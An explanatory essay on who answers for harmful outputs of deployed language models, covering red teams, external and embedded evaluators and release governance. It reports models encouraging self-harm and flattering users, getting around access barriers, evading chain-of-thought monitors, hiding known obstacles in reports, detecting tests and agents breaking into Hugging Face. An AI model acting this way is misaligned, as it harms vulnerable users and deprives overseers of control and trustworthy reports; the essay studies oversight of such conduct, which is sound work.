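# Who answers for harmful outputs of deployed language models: developers, internal red teams and external researchers

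## Harmful outputs and four meanings of responsibility

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Companies train these models on very large collections of writing and sell access to them as chatbots, tutors, search tools and customer-service agents. Sometimes a model's answer harms someone. Several groups look for such answers, including the company's own staff, outside specialists under contract and researchers who work uninvited. Lawyers, companies and researchers disagree about who should answer for the harmful outputs that still reach users.

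A harmful output is text, an image or advice from a model that injures someone or materially helps someone injure others. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides to release it. A deployer is a business that builds a developer's model into its own product or service. One company can be both. OpenAI, for example, trains models and runs ChatGPT on them.

An invented case, which combines failures that developers have described, helps distinguish the parties. A small company sells a companion app that runs on another firm's model. When a user in distress writes to the app, it first gives the number of a crisis line. Hundreds of messages later, it has stopped mentioning the crisis line. It now agrees that things are hopeless and encourages the user to self-harm.

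### From training to the user

Many people had a chance to prevent that answer, beginning with the ones who trained the model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff start from a base model and train it further on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The people who choose and weight the signals therefore shape how the chatbot behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting excessive agreeableness. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and such agreement can be dangerous for somebody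 in despair.

Testers had the next chance. A red team deliberately tries to make a system fail so that someone can fix the failure. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, divides the work into four steps: set up the team and its objectives, write and enter attack prompts, identify which ones produced harmful outputs, then act on the findings and perhaps publish them. Both developers and deployers can run red teams. They look for failures such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Peter Henderson explained in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) that researchers have built jailbreaks from images as well as text.

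The companion app's harmful output came during a long, despairing conversation, without a jailbreak, and tests aimed at attackers can miss such cases. In 2025, the safety tests that could block a release at OpenAI mostly covered direct harms by malicious users, although the company also tested answers about suicide and health.

Then somebody has to approve the release. Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and a small trial group of users liked the new version, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company launched anyway, finished the rollout on a Friday and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. That night its staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's messages), and on Monday they began restoring the old version.

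The deployer also writes a system prompt, which can strongly affect the model's answers. In June 2026 Anthropic released the models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 with some known regressions in their responses to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. It reported that updates to the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chatbot, had largely dealt with these regressions. But a deployer that uses a model through the developer's programming interface does not automatically get that prompt. Anthropic's tests of the later Opus 5 found that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than through the interface with no system prompt. The companion app's engineers could therefore have prevented the answer, or made it more likely, with a few lines in their system prompt.

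The last barrier is usually a classifier, a second program that scores outputs and blocks the dangerous ones. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's classifiers had let some content through because they rated its severity too low. The same post describes the failure in the invented case. ChatGPT may point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, then after many messages give an answer that its training should have prevented. An outside researcher might have noticed this weeks earlier, but might not have found anyone to report it to.

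### Why some harmful outputs remain

Residual harm is harm from outputs that still occur after all testing and safeguards are in place. It persists partly because users can type anything, in any order and at any length, while a red team can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, under controlled conditions that, as Ofcom points out, do not always match real use. The number of users also means that even rare failures can affect many people. The newsletter Platformer estimated from figures OpenAI published in 2025 that about 1.2 million people a week had conversations with ChatGPT that indicated plans to harm themselves. If a safeguard failed for one in a thousand of them, it would fail for 1,200 people a week.

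*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on accountability for language models, cites a proof that any computable language model, whatever its design or size, must state falsehoods on some inputs. The proof covers only false statements, but experience so far suggests that any model will also encourage self-harm on some inputs.

Harm also depends on context. A request for help with a farewell letter is ordinary from someone changing jobs but alarming from someone who mentioned suicide an hour earlier. Anthropic concedes that users' intentions are often ambiguous and that the right response is not always clear. The warning may even be in a different conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes about earlier signs of danger, which the system keeps for a limited time and uses in later chats.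 With these and other changes, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across several conversations. OpenAI used test conversations it had designed to be hard, so the figures don't measure how often real users still get a dangerous answer.

A company also can't simply make every filter stricter, because a stricter threshold catches more dangerous answers but blocks more harmless ones too, including some that a troubled person might need. Chaturvedi and colleagues argue that somebody should have to justify, on the record, the choice of threshold for detecting false statements. The choice of threshold for a self-harm classifier should be justified in the same way.

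Finally, the model people use may differ from the one that was tested. Developers change the model, its filters and its system prompt after release, and deployers change their own prompts and the documents they feed in. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Newer versions are also not safer in every area. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 (a developer's published description of a model's tests, risks and safeguards) reports better results than Opus 5 in extended conversations about biological weapons and worse ones on surveillance and influence operations. Results on mental health were about the same.

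### Four meanings of "responsible"

People who argue over who is responsible for the companion app's answer often mean different things by "responsible". The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart separated several senses of the word, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) applies four of them to AI systems: role, causal, moral and legal. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on AI in military teams, lists plain questions that correspond to them: whose duty was it to do something about this (role), what made it happen (causal), who is answerable (moral) and who is liable (legal)?

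For harmful outputs, the four meanings of responsibility are having the task of finding the flaw, having caused the harm, owing an explanation and a repair, and owing compensation. The duty to explain is part of what Porter and colleagues call moral responsibility, under which others can fairly ask an actor to justify its conduct. The duty to repair comes from Chaturvedi and colleagues, whose definition of accountability includes correction and redress.

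In the companion-app case, a different party can be responsible in each of the four senses. Suppose the developer hired an outside firm to red-team long conversations about self-harm, and the firm ran only short ones. The firm was responsible for the task. Suppose also that an engineer at the deployer cut the safety instructions from the system prompt to save money. The engineer caused the harm, because the app would have kept offering the crisis line with those instructions in place. The developer owes the explanation and the repair, because only its staff can find out why the model's training stopped working after hundreds of messages and retrain it. The deployer owes compensation if a court applies vicarious liability, the rule that an employer can be made to pay for an employee's wrong.

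The engineer is not the only cause. Porter and colleagues count an actor as a cause if its contribution was a necessary element in some set of conditions sufficient for the harm, and the developer's choice of reward signals also meets that test. In their scheme, causation is necessary for legal liability and for moral blame but never sufficient for either. However, *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, observes that an employer can be vicariously liable without having contributed causally, which casts doubt on the claim that causation is necessary for legal liability.

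That paper also describes three ways a task can go wrong: nobody assigns it, two parties are assigned it, or nobody communicates it. The April 2025 episode at OpenAI looks like an example of the first. Researchers there were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, yet no test in the release process tracked sycophancy.

Only people and institutions can answer for a model's harmful outputs. Porter and colleagues note that no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, so it cannot owe a duty or pay damages, and they regard talk of transferring moral responsibility to it as illegitimate.

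Two legal rules on compensation recur in the debate. One is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In common-law countries, the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty.

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm they caused even if they took care. In strict product liability, the dispute is over whether the product was defective.

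In the invented case, a negligence claim would depend on whether a careful deployer would have kept the safety instructions. Under strict liability, that question would matter much less. Real claims of this kind have reached the courts, and OpenAI reports that several mental-health cases over ChatGPT now form a single proceeding in California.

### Who can be made to answer at each stage

A duty to explain means little unless someone can demand the explanation and check it against a record. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed who is answerable for what across a language model's life cycle. They searched five databases for work from January 2022 to March 2026, found 4,512 records, kept 122 studies and added 12 regulatory and standards documents. They call an actor accountable when it must justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, that can question it, judge it and impose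 consequences. Their scheme assigns each party inside the supply chain its own contribution and records.

| Party | What it contributes | Records that others can hold it to |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, the model, the release | Model documentation, evaluation reports |
| Firm that adapts the model | Specialised training, safety patches | Records of that training |
| Deployer's engineers | Prompts, tools, filters | Application logs, reasons for design choices |
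| Deployer's management | Policies, roles, power to override | Governance policy, audit trails |
| Professional who uses the output | Interpretation and judgement | Review records, sign-off |

Chaturvedi and colleagues write that accountability most often breaks down between the deployer and the developer. A deployer can give orders to its own engineers but not to the company that trained the model. If the model has a flaw, the deployer can switch to another one, rely on its contract or hope that regulation obliges the developer to act. Chaturvedi and colleagues base their claim on reasoning about who has authority over whom, not on incident counts, and present their framework as a synthesis that still needs validation. They rated 28 of the 122 studies as high quality. The literature covers enforcement and redress less often than any other part of accountability, though an injured user would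 care about them most.

The scheme also fits a consumer chatbot imperfectly because it assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it, as a doctor might read a generated summary. Nobody reviews the companion app's messages before they reach its user, so the table's last row is empty.

### The problem of many hands

With this many parties, each can blame another. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. Thompson was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. The usual responses were to blame whoever was at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility, and argued for judging individuals by what they caused and whether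 they acted voluntarily, while examining their excuses closely.

Blame can also fall on whoever is nearest. Porter and colleagues give the example of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures at the company. A companion app has no safety driver, so the nearest person is the user, who could be blamed in the same way.

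Thompson (2014) argued in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that responsible individuals are easier to identify when the outcome is described more specifically. Perhaps no single person caused the environmental damage from a huge oil spill, but particular people failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, dozens of people may have contributed to a user's harm, but only a handful to the red team's decision to test only short conversations. Thompson also argued that ignorance is a weak excuse when a fault is so common that any competent official should expect it. After OpenAI described in August 2025 how safeguards can weaken over long conversations, other developers and deployers could hardly claim that the problem was unforeseeable.

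Thompson conceded that this only goes so far, because everyone's fair share of blame for a disaster can add up to less than the damage. He proposed appointing specific people in advance to monitor how the organisation works and get its defects corrected, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect the job. Thompson admitted that this adds to the number of people involved, but these overseers have precisely defined duties. They also need to be free of conflicting duties. Before the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, for example, the US agency that policed the safety of offshore drilling was also supposed to promote drilling.

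By that standard, OpenAI's account of its April 2025 release is candid but incomplete. The company described the launch as "the wrong call", set out the evidence it had for and against launching, and promised that problems with a model's behaviour would block future launches. It did not say who had made the decision or who would have the power to stop the next launch.

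## Internal safety teams and the decision to release

At the large developers, internal red teams choose which harms to look for, attack early versions of a model, report what they find to the people who train it and build its filters, and help describe the remaining problems in a system card. Senior managers, not the red teams, then decide whether those problems are acceptable and whether to release the model.

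### Choosing which harms to test

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two ways of drawing up the list of harms. For catastrophic misuse, staff began with an imagined attacker. They wrote three biological weapons scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker, and traced each from first idea to finished weapon to find where a model's help would matter most. Their cyberattack scenarios include a self-spreading exploit against widely used software and a break-in at international financial systems.

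The company builds its tests for everyday harms, such as self-harm and violence, from difficult real conversations that earlier models handled badly. In some of these conversations, the danger becomes clear only when the messages are read together. Separate tests for users under 18 cover six areas, including eating disorders and emotional reliance.

Building tests from past failures is a good way to stop those failures from recurring. Such tests are less useful against harms that nobody has reported yet, and they also limit what everyone who relies on the results will see. A team that was never asked to examine hundred-message conversations will report no problems with the hypothetical companion app.

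### Attacking early versions

Microsoft's AI red team, in its 2025 report on red teaming 100 generative AI products, distinguishes benchmarks, which use fixed sets of questions to compare models on harms people already understand, from red teaming, which searches for failures that no benchmark contains yet. The team uses software to send far more attacks than people could type, but stresses that people still have to judge the results. One case study examined how a chatbot responds to a user in distress, where an answer can be wrong even if it contains no forbidden words.

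OpenAI has automated much of the work of attacking its own models. Attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, wrote a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. With the production filters switched off, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the prompts about cyberattacks and 98.3% of those about severe violence. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59.0% and 48.3%. The comparison favors Astra because the attackers were instructed to write prompts that beat earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra can't simply have learned to refuse one attacker's style of prompt.

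Tests with fixed prompts also understate what a patient attacker can do. If each try has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of a hundred tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. OpenAI therefore runs a second test in which the attackers read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the *n* attempts allowed.

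Self-harm needs a different test because the user is usually not attacking the model. OpenAI simulates distressed users whose next message depends on the model's last answer, and checks every answer in the conversation. This resembles what went wrong in the companion app much more closely than a test of single questions would. Astra did better than its predecessor on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

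Google and Anthropic also combine automated and human testing. Google's *Responsibility & Safety* says that an internal team constantly runs automated attacks on the company's Gemini models, which has helped protect them against malicious instructions hidden in material they read. The AI Agent Index, a public database of AI agents, quotes Google as saying that trust and safety teams and external raters red-team the Gemini app for unknown problems. Anthropic ran an automated assessment of Mythos 5 for deception and cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model, and rated the level of such behaviour as low. It expected the same of Fable 5 because the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

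### Turning findings into training and filters

Developers can respond to a finding by changing the model itself or the programs around it. Google (2026) lists further training as a way to change the model, and safety filters and conditional system instructions as changes around it. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers, so an input that defeats one is less likely to defeat the other.

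After a fix, testers try the old attacks again. Astra resisted the historical jailbreaks OpenAI evaluated, but testers found new ones that got it to help develop exploits. Staff added mitigations for the new jailbreaks and kept testing them. After the tightening, Astra's safety score on biology requests with both peaceful and harmful uses rose from 0.911 to 0.970, but the tightening also slightly lowered its score for not refusing harmless biology requests, from 0.989 to 0.978.

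The next version can lose some of the gain. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, eleven weeks after Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) highlighted OpenAI's statement in the system card that it had adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks get worse. He thought it good that OpenAI said so plainly, and noted that the adjustment only partly made up for the loss.

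### Weaknesses disclosed at release

A good system card lists the problems the developer failed to fix. In Astra's system card, OpenAI acknowledges that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, so it aims to make finding them take more time and resources. When Astra met a barrier such as an access-denied message during a workplace task, it tried to get around it in 19% of test runs, compared with 64% for its predecessor. Under adversarial testing, it could sometimes also evade monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI later added results for a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, which scored worse than its predecessor on self-harm tests for users under 18, though OpenAI found that the difference was not statistically significant.

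OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on "blocker deception". According to Mowshowitz, the new models were more likely than Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, which makes every other result less reliable, since a model may behave better in a test than in use. He argued that if tests become more misleading while scores stay level, the developer's position is getting worse.

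Some of Anthropic's disclosures concern its choice of safeguards. On 1 September 2026 it released one model in two forms: Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1 under a different level of safeguards. Fable's extra safeguards prevent certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports Anthropic's warning that such precautions in the earlier Fable 5 are imperfect and can also interfere with legitimate work. Anthropic released Fable 5 with known regressions in its answers to suicidal users.

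Google discloses less about its red teaming. The safety results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) are scores from automated evaluations. They exclude human evaluation and red teaming, so they don't show what people found when they tried to break the model.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 before it had published a model card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming". When the card arrived, the AI governance expert Kevin Bankston complained to Fortune that it lacked details of red teaming. Outsiders could not tell why the details were missing. Bankston suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have finished them and decided to withhold the results until the model left its preview stage.

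A card published promptly can still change after people have relied on it. OpenAI published Astra's card on launch day, 3 September 2026. Six days later it expanded the discussion of limitations, noting that an absence of failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model would be reliable in other settings. On 22 September it corrected Astra's health scores, which had come from a wrongly configured test. To its credit, OpenAI logged both changes publicly, but deployers who chose the model before the first revision had only the less cautious version.

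### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's internal report on Astra's safeguards went to the company's Safety Advisory Group, a staff panel, which made a recommendation. The company's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for severe risks, the chief executive or someone the chief executive names makes the decision and may reject the group's advice. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

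Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since revised, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether to deploy a model, after asking for comments from inside and outside the company. Before deployment, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The board had a chance to object, but the policy did not require its approval for each launch.

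Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the newest of these documents. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, its main rule is that before broad deployment, an internal governance body must approve a safety case, meaning a documented argument that the model's risks are under control. The examples of such bodies in an earlier version of the framework were all councils inside Google. Google DeepMind undertakes to involve outside parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves the company to judge when that is. An analysis titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the update overall but called its new governance section thin, because the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

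None of these arrangements gives the red team a veto, and a dangerous finding doesn't automatically stop a launch. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, and OpenAI released it after adding heavier safeguards.

In 2026 the US government intervened from outside. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company showed officials its plans before the June launch and, at their request, began with a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. The same month, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after an export-control directive, according to a summary by the software firm Bike4Mind. The government could evidently overrule a developer, though an export-control directive is a blunt way to do it.

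The frameworks are also limited to severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A chatbot that encourages despairing users to self-harm does not come near their thresholds, however many users it affects. The frameworks' chains of advice and approval therefore give little indication of who would stop a model with that fault. OpenAI had to face this question in April 2025.

### The sycophancy update of April 2025

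By OpenAI's account, the expert testers who had doubts about its overly agreeable GPT-4o update were mostly worried about tone and style. Nobody flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI considered holding back the update because of a few subjective impressions, but released it because the automated scores and the user trial looked good.

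The trial results were poor evidence on this question. People tend to like a chatbot that agrees with them, so a trial that measures what users like will favour one that flatters them. The update's training had already given weight to users' thumbs-up ratings, and the trial then partly rewarded the same quality. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were the only evidence that did not depend on how much users enjoyed being agreed with.

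The change to the system prompt on the Sunday night was a stopgap. Restoring the earlier model took about another 24 hours because staff had to keep the service stable.

OpenAI promised afterwards to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good.

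One of the new tests, a measure of sycophancy, appeared that August in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, but the company was still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) added benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI made the accompanying update with help from more than 170 mental health experts and credits it with cutting unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. A year later, Astra's card reported the simulated conversations with distressed users. The company can now measure harms that it could not measure at the time of the GPT-4o update.

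It is harder to establish whether such a measurement would block a launch. OpenAI had listed deception among the problems that could block one, yet it released GPT-6.2 after finding that the models more often left known obstacles out of their reports. It may have judged the change too small to matter, and a promise to treat something as a possible reason for delay doesn't require a delay every time. But publishing a bad result is easier than holding back a product because of it. The real test of the 2025 promise would come if another model had excellent metrics before launch but made a few testers uneasy.

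### A developer judging its own model

Critics object that the company that profits from a release also chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides what counts as safe enough. This can go wrong even when everyone is honest. In April 2025, the evidence against launching was a feeling, while the evidence in favor consisted of measurements, which a company in a hurry will usually find more persuasive.

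The developers' best answer is that nobody else knows the model as well or can test it in time. OpenAI's internal attackers could read Astra's chain of thought and the private rules behind its safeguards, neither of which ordinary users see. This helped them work out why an attack had failed and improve it. One part of their automated testing used the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or almost 23 years of computing on a single chip. OpenAI also releases models quickly, going from the GPT-5.6 preview to GPT-6.2 in under five months, with Astra in between.

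This is a strong argument for having an internal team test first, but not for giving the developer the last word. The developer can give outsiders the access they lack. Before GPT-6.2's launch, OpenAI gave outside biosecurity testers versions with safeguards removed, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how their warning about an early variant that rarely refused led to an updated one. The developer also controls how much time there is for testing, since it picks the launch date. And knowing how the model works, even exactly how often a safeguard fails, doesn't give an engineer special authority to decide how much risk to accept on behalf of millions of users.

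### What an internal red team can answer for

It is fair to hold an internal red team responsible for how well it searches for harmful outputs. If it was asked to test answers about self-harm and tried only short conversations, after OpenAI and others had described how safeguards weaken in long ones, it is responsible for the omission. It should also be held responsible for reporting candidly. A team that lowers a severity rating to avoid delaying a launch, or leaves an awkward doubt out of its report, has failed at its job even if the model turns out to be harmless.

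An internal red team can't be held responsible for every flaw it misses. Microsoft's team concluded from testing 100 products that securing AI systems is never complete, and a limited budget or short deadline further reduces what a team can find. If managers allow ten days for work that needs sixty, the team should tell them clearly what it did not test. Once it has done so, the managers are responsible for having allowed too little time.

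An internal safety team cannot answer for a release it did not control. OpenAI's testers in April 2025 might be criticised for not saying precisely what bothered them, since "the tone feels off" is easier to dismiss than "it agrees with users who are wrong". But they raised the doubt, and others chose to launch. To divide responsibility in this way, an outsider would need to know what the testers reported, what they recommended and who overrode them. OpenAI keeps the full report on Astra's safeguards internal, partly because it could help attackers. The published summary names the Safety Advisory Group and "OpenAI leadership", but no individual who accepted the remaining risk.

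## Outside experts working under contract

Developers also bring in outside experts under contract for two kinds of work. Red-teamers attack a model and report their findings to the developer, whose staff decide how to respond. External evaluators test a model or review the developer's safety work, then publish their own conclusions. In both cases, the developer controls how much the experts see, and its contracts affect how much the public learns.

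### How an external red-teaming campaign works

OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched DALL-E 2, an image generator, in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's method as of November 2024 and gives four purposes for it. The first was to discover new risks, as when testers found that GPT-4o's speech mode sometimes imitated the user's own voice. The second was to find ways around safeguards. Testers got past DALL-E's defences against sexual images with "visual synonyms", requests for harmless things that look like forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. The third was to gain knowledge that its staff lacked, so it asked scientists to check how well its o1 models could write plans for biological experiments. The fourth was to get the opinion of people with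 less stake in the launch, because the public would find their results easier to trust.

The company's internal teams usually decide initially what a campaign should test, because they have seen the early results and know what the new model should be able to do. Ideally, they write down what could go wrong in each area, who could be harmed, and who or what would cause the harm. They prioritized natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might seek power for GPT-4, but focused more on misleading images and bias for DALL-E 3.

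The company then looks for experts who match its list of harms. It may recruit individual specialists, academic groups or firms that sell red-teaming, and it tries to vary their professions, ages, languages and home countries. Testers can add to the list once they start, but the original list still influences what they look for. For violence and self-harm, the white paper's sample question is whether the model refuses to give answers that support or enable them. A tester could answer that question with a few direct requests and never try the kind of long conversation in which the hypothetical companion app failed.

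Next, OpenAI decides which version of the model the testers will get. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four levels of access.

| Version testers receive | What they can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | What the unprotected model can do, early enough to influence training | It is harder to use and may understate the finished model's abilities |
| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether the model's refusals work | The released product will have different protections |
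| Before release, with safeguards in the model and the system around it | Whether filters and similar protections work | Monitoring and enforcement may still be missing |
| After release | How the real product behaves | Users already have it |

Early testing leaves the most time for repairs, but the results may be out of date by launch. Testing the released product gives the most realistic results, but only after the public has been exposed to the risk. Even then, the tests cover only the developer's own product. The companion app ran on another firm's model with its own system prompt, so somebody would have had to test the app separately.

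The testers also receive instructions that describe the model and its safeguards, explain how to use the testing interface and list the priorities. Testers looking for unknown risks may be free to choose what to test, while those in a more structured campaign are given the subjects and imagined attackers in advance. The interface also affects what testers can do. API access lets them send prompts automatically, the ordinary chat window shows them what users will see, and a special tool can display several answers side by side.

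Each tester writes up findings in a set format, which usually includes the exact prompt and answer or the whole conversation, the type of harm, and a risk rating with reasons. OpenAI's staff then decide whether each example breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable, but the company makes the decision. The steps of the campaign don't include telling testers what happened to their findings.

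A good finding can remain useful after the testing campaign ends. Testers of DALL-E 3 found gaps involving self-harm imagery, sexual content and misleading pictures. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many variations on their prompts, then used an automated classifier to check that the system refused or safely rewrote them. The company could rerun such a test on later versions with little effort. A tester's vague sense that a long conversation was going wrong would be harder to turn into a reusable test.

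### The testers' working conditions

Someone who tests answers about self-harm has to think like a person in danger, or one who wants to harm others, and then read the model's replies. Ahmad and colleagues warn that such work can cause psychological harm, especially to people from marginalised groups, and call mental health support, fair pay and informed consent crucial. They give no pay rates and don't describe the support OpenAI's red-teamers received, so readers can't tell from their account whether the company met that standard.

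Confidentiality could make the work harder to bear. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require outside assessors to keep their own work product strictly confidential. If individual red-teamers sign similar terms, a tester disturbed by a conversation with an unreleased model could not freely describe it to a friend or a therapist. An exception for medical care would place almost no burden on the developer.

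Ahmad and colleagues expect automated attacks to reduce the time people spend reading harmful material. The remaining work will be more demanding, because judging an expert-level answer takes an expert and a well-defended model takes longer to break. Testers also get early access to new models, which can give their own research or business a head start. The white paper treats this as a problem of fairness to competitors. Early access also gives testers a reason to stay on good terms with the company they are criticising.

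### From red-teaming to independent evaluation

Developers have since moved towards giving outsiders larger questions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work that the company distinguishes from red-teaming.

In an independent evaluation, an outside organisation uses its own methods to reach a conclusion about a model. For GPT-5, outside organisations examined long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. Testers in biology and cybersecurity received versions with and without safeguards. Several other organisations could read the model's chain of thought, which might reveal that the model was deliberately doing badly on a test. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI reported giving outside groups both early versions and final launch candidates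 of its o3 model.

In a methodology review, outsiders check the developer's tests instead of running their own. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI staff had retrained the model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, and few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the work. The reviewers spent several weeks examining the methods and results, then recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting the others. The third kind is expert probing. Biologists, for example, tried their own scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request however harmful, and rated how much it would help a novice.

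All these assessors signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Several published detailed reports. METR wrote about GPT-5, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, wrote about o1. But under the published contract excerpts, anything an assessor discovered by using an unreleased model was confidential, and so were the terms of the agreement. An assessor would have needed written permission to report a serious flaw in a model that OpenAI kept for internal use, or to tell the public how narrow its assignment had been. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model would be several generations old.

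METR worked under a similar restriction in early 2026, when several companies gave it access to their most capable internal models. It first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, METR wrote the public version, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### Moving evaluators inside the company

Testing a finished model from outside also misses some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons: a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, some risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. In an embedded assessment, outside staff work inside the developer with access to its systems, people or documents, which directly addresses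 the first two problems.

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) trace the short history of embedding outside assessors in AI companies. Most of them work at GovAI, an AI policy research institute. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses unknown to the company. In July and August METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators could not question the model involved. They also had too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

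That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise soon after. The companies then had to write these promises into contracts.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which get less access and narrower rights to publish.

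OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations instead of one. OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit laboratory that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that analyses what happens inside a model as it works), and gave each a specific subject.

| Evaluator | Subject | Extent of the work |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models and safety practices | Six staff with ongoing access |
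| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour that existing tests may have missed | One very large training run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Analysis mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

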